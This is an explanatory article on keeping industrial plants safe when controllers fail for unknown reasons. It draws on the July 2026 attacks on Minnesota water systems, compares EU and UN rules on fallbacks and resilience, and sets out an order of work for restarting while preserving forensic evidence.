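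CISA's April 2026 guide on zero trust in industrial systems raises a related problem with this security approach, in which a network checks every user and device that requests access, even those already inside it. Refusing a doubtful login usually does little harm in an office, but in a plant the refused user may be an operator trying to close a valve during a fault or attack that has also taken down the login server. A check that blocks all commands when it fails is secure, but it is safe only if staff can still run essential equipment from a local panel.

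### The manual fallback in Minnesota

The attack on more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026 tested manual control in many towns at once. According to public accounts, the attackers targeted ordinary controllers and communications, which are part of conventional automation, one of the two fallbacks in the guidance.

At about 12:30 am on Monday 27 July, 14 lift stations, which pump wastewater uphill, went offline in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) quotes the public works director, Michael Thompson, as saying the city then disconnected its systems from outside networks and "just went to a full manual operation". Staff visited the stations and towers to check that they were working.

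So many failures at once were very unlikely to be separate breakdowns. But the affected equipment communicated over a cellular network, so an outage at the phone company could have looked much like a cyberattack, even with other cities reporting trouble. On Monday the city still said only that it suspected a cyberattack. Disconnecting the equipment and sending crews was right in either case, since the remote link wasn't working anyway.

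The crews had to act quickly because sewage kept arriving. Thompson said that if the stations had stopped pumping, wastewater could have filled the pipes and entered basements. According to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026), the city restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the outage began, and water levels and quality were unaffected. Staff were still making manual checks a week later.

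In Braham, a town of about 1,700, the operator found the pump stopped when the water tower needed refilling. The mayor, Nate George, said there was power but "no controls", according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) reports that the city announced at about 9:30 am that its plant was offline "for an unknown reason" and blamed a cyberattack a few hours later. Unlike the officials at Oldsmar, the city had asked residents to use less water, a useful precaution, without guessing at the cause.

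Accounts differ on who stopped the plant. The city said the attackers shut down the controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant. McLaughlin reports for NPR that crews took the plant offline while they investigated. Both could be true if the crews shut down whatever was still running. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that workers isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes. The tower normally holds enough water for two days.

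Restoring the water took much less time than returning to normal operation. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reported on 4 August that Braham's plant was still disconnected from the internet and that staff were running it by hand. The Journal (2026) described the same arrangement on 8 August, 12 days after the attack. Braham's public works department has two people, and they could change the treatment only from inside the plant. If the plant needed someone there around the clock, each would have to work 84 hours a week.

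The city administrator, Kevin Stahl, told WNOV (2026) that staff can change the town's chemical feed rates only from inside the plant. An intruder could therefore stop the water but could not remotely raise the chemical dose, which was the danger at Oldsmar.

Braham's plant is the only one in Minnesota publicly known to have stopped. Maple Plain's services kept running, but the mayor declared a local emergency to speed up help and coordinate resources, according to City of Maple Plain (2026). Stengle and Tucker report that state officials counted a system as affected if they confirmed malicious activity in its technology, even if no one lost service, so the state's count can overstate the disruption.

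Minnesota was fairly lucky compared with some other states. The FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's joint alert of 30 July, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), covered incidents in at least seven states. The agencies found that the harm depended on which equipment an attacker had reached, what that equipment did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. On the same day, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". It later counted more than 100 attacked water systems in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

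These towns all switched to manual control without needing to know who was responsible. Days later, the state still had not identified the attackers, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the attack.

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency advise utilities to practise manual operation and routinely test their backups and standby systems. A useful test would measure how many people manual operation takes. Suppose 14 lift stations each need a visit every two hours, and a visit takes 20 minutes including the drive. One crew would need 4 hours and 40 minutes to visit them all, so the utility needs three crews at all times. A utility with only one crew could not carry out its manual procedure for long.

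Minnesota already requires water systems that use industrial control technology to complete a cybersecurity assessment every year, according to the Minnesota Department of Health. One option is a federal questionnaire of about 35 questions. State inspectors discuss any problem that could affect the supply of safe water and set a deadline for fixing it. An assessment can find a missing fallback, but testing whether two people can run the plant for 12 days requires a drill.

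### Binding rules in Europe and for automated cars

The table compares three binding texts as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Dates | Does the duty depend on the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 | No, it covers accidental and intentional corruption |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since August 2024. The original Act set August 2026 for AI in critical infrastructure, and the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Partly, because faults and attacks have separate paragraphs |
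| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | No, the response depends mainly on how severe the failure is |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to a rule for anomalies of unknown cause. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption. Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and faults in their hardware or logic must not create one. The 2006 directive, which applies until January, covers faults and outside influences but does not mention malicious attempts.

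The regulation favours stopping. A machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once it has received a stop command. If it has wireless controls, a lost connection must not create a hazard. These requirements suit a factory robot, which can usually stop without hurting anyone. They are less helpful for a town's water pump, because the regulation is about harm from the machine itself, so a pump that stops safely could probably comply even if the town runs out of water.

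Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Under that paragraph, redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may provide this resilience. Another paragraph requires protection against people who try to alter the system's behaviour, for example by manipulating its training data or inputs.

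A manufacturer has to meet both requirements, so it cannot escape responsibility by blaming an attacker. But neither paragraph says what the system should do while the cause is unknown, and fail-safe plans are only one permitted method. The Act separately requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, where appropriate and proportionate. The manufacturer still has to work out what counts as a safe state for a process that cannot simply stop.

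Whether the Act covers a monitoring system also depends on the cause it looks for. The Act's preamble lists water-pressure monitoring systems as an example of safety components but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI monitor that looks for burst mains could therefore be high-risk, while one that looks only for network intruders would not be. A detector that combines network traffic with physical measurements would probably count, because its purpose is not solely cybersecurity.

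UN Regulation No. 157 specifies the fallback in much more detail. It covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while a driver remains available, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. When the system detects a failure or an unplanned event such as bad weather, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

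Those 10 seconds suit a system that can still detect the road. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, it needs about another 163 metres to stop. The car therefore has to drive more than half a kilometre on the sensors it had when the problem began. If those sensors are giving false readings, slowing down earlier would be safer, but the car can do that only if it flags the readings as possibly false.

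Regulation No. 157 has no separate fallback for an attack and relies on another UN rule, Regulation No. 155, for cybersecurity. That division works if the car treats any loss of reliable sensing as a failure, whatever caused it. It works badly if an attack produces plausible readings, because the car doesn't detect a failure and so doesn't begin a fallback.

These rules would not have governed the robotaxis in San Francisco, since the United States does not use the UN system and Regulation No. 157 assumes a driver in the car. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving, which includes vehicles without drivers, and sent it on for a vote planned for June. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the vehicle is safe.

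### Restarting quickly and preserving evidence

After an unexplained stop, people responsible for safety and operations want to repair the equipment and restart it. Security staff want to leave it untouched, because the altered program, logs and memory contents may show what happened. If a sewage station stays off until investigators arrive, houses may flood. But restarting equipment without an investigation may let an intruder return, as happened after the first Triton shutdown.

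Even a correct repair can destroy evidence, because restoring a backup overwrites the program that someone may have changed. In their statement, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency tell utilities to check that a backup is clean before using it, to review the logs and settings of connected devices, and to wipe and reinstall any device the attackers seem to have reached. They do not mention copying a device before wiping it, so a crew in a hurry could follow the advice and erase the only record of the attack.

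Contracts can make it more likely that a utility gets forensic help after an incident. *From Warning To Reality* (Nitzsche, 2026) reports that some affected utilities struggled to get this help, and warns that a supplier's duties may end once the system is running again. Nitzsche works for ABB, which sells security products to such utilities, so his recommendations deserve some caution, but a utility can easily check his point about contracts. He also says that plants with clean backups recovered within hours, while those without tested backups faced long periods of manual operation.

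A plant can avoid most of the conflict by agreeing on an order of work beforehand:

1. Isolate the suspect controller from outside networks without cutting its power.
2. Run the essential equipment by hand, or bring it to a safe state if it has one.
3. Copy the controller's program, settings and logs.
4. Install a spare controller with a backup that staff have checked, and keep the original for investigators.
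5. Restart, with remote access off until the investigation is finished.

The spare is the most useful part, because the plant can run on it while investigators spend days on the original. If there is no spare, the copying has to fit into the time that storage or manual operation provides. Suppose Braham's tower was half full when the well stopped, leaving about a day's water. A 90-minute restart and an hour of copying would still leave most of that day. A lift station may have far less time, so its crew should start pumping by hand before copying anything. If manual pumping is impossible and sewage is about to overflow, the crew has to restore the pump first and will lose some evidence.

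European rules require manufacturers to build some evidence collection into their products. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to safety-critical software, whether or not the changes were legitimate. UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of attempted and successful attacks. Regulation No. 157 requires cars to record events such as requests to the driver, severe failures and the start of an emergency stop. This evidence would also help diagnose faults, since a legitimate update can break a machine.

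Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it does not have to wait for their permission. The rule covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a 90-minute outage like Braham's would probably not count.

Automatic records help little if the only copy is in the controller that a crew has to wipe. The joint guidance recommends designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems lasting access to the plant. A waterworks that sends its controller logs to a separate computer every few minutes would lose very little evidence by restarting at once.
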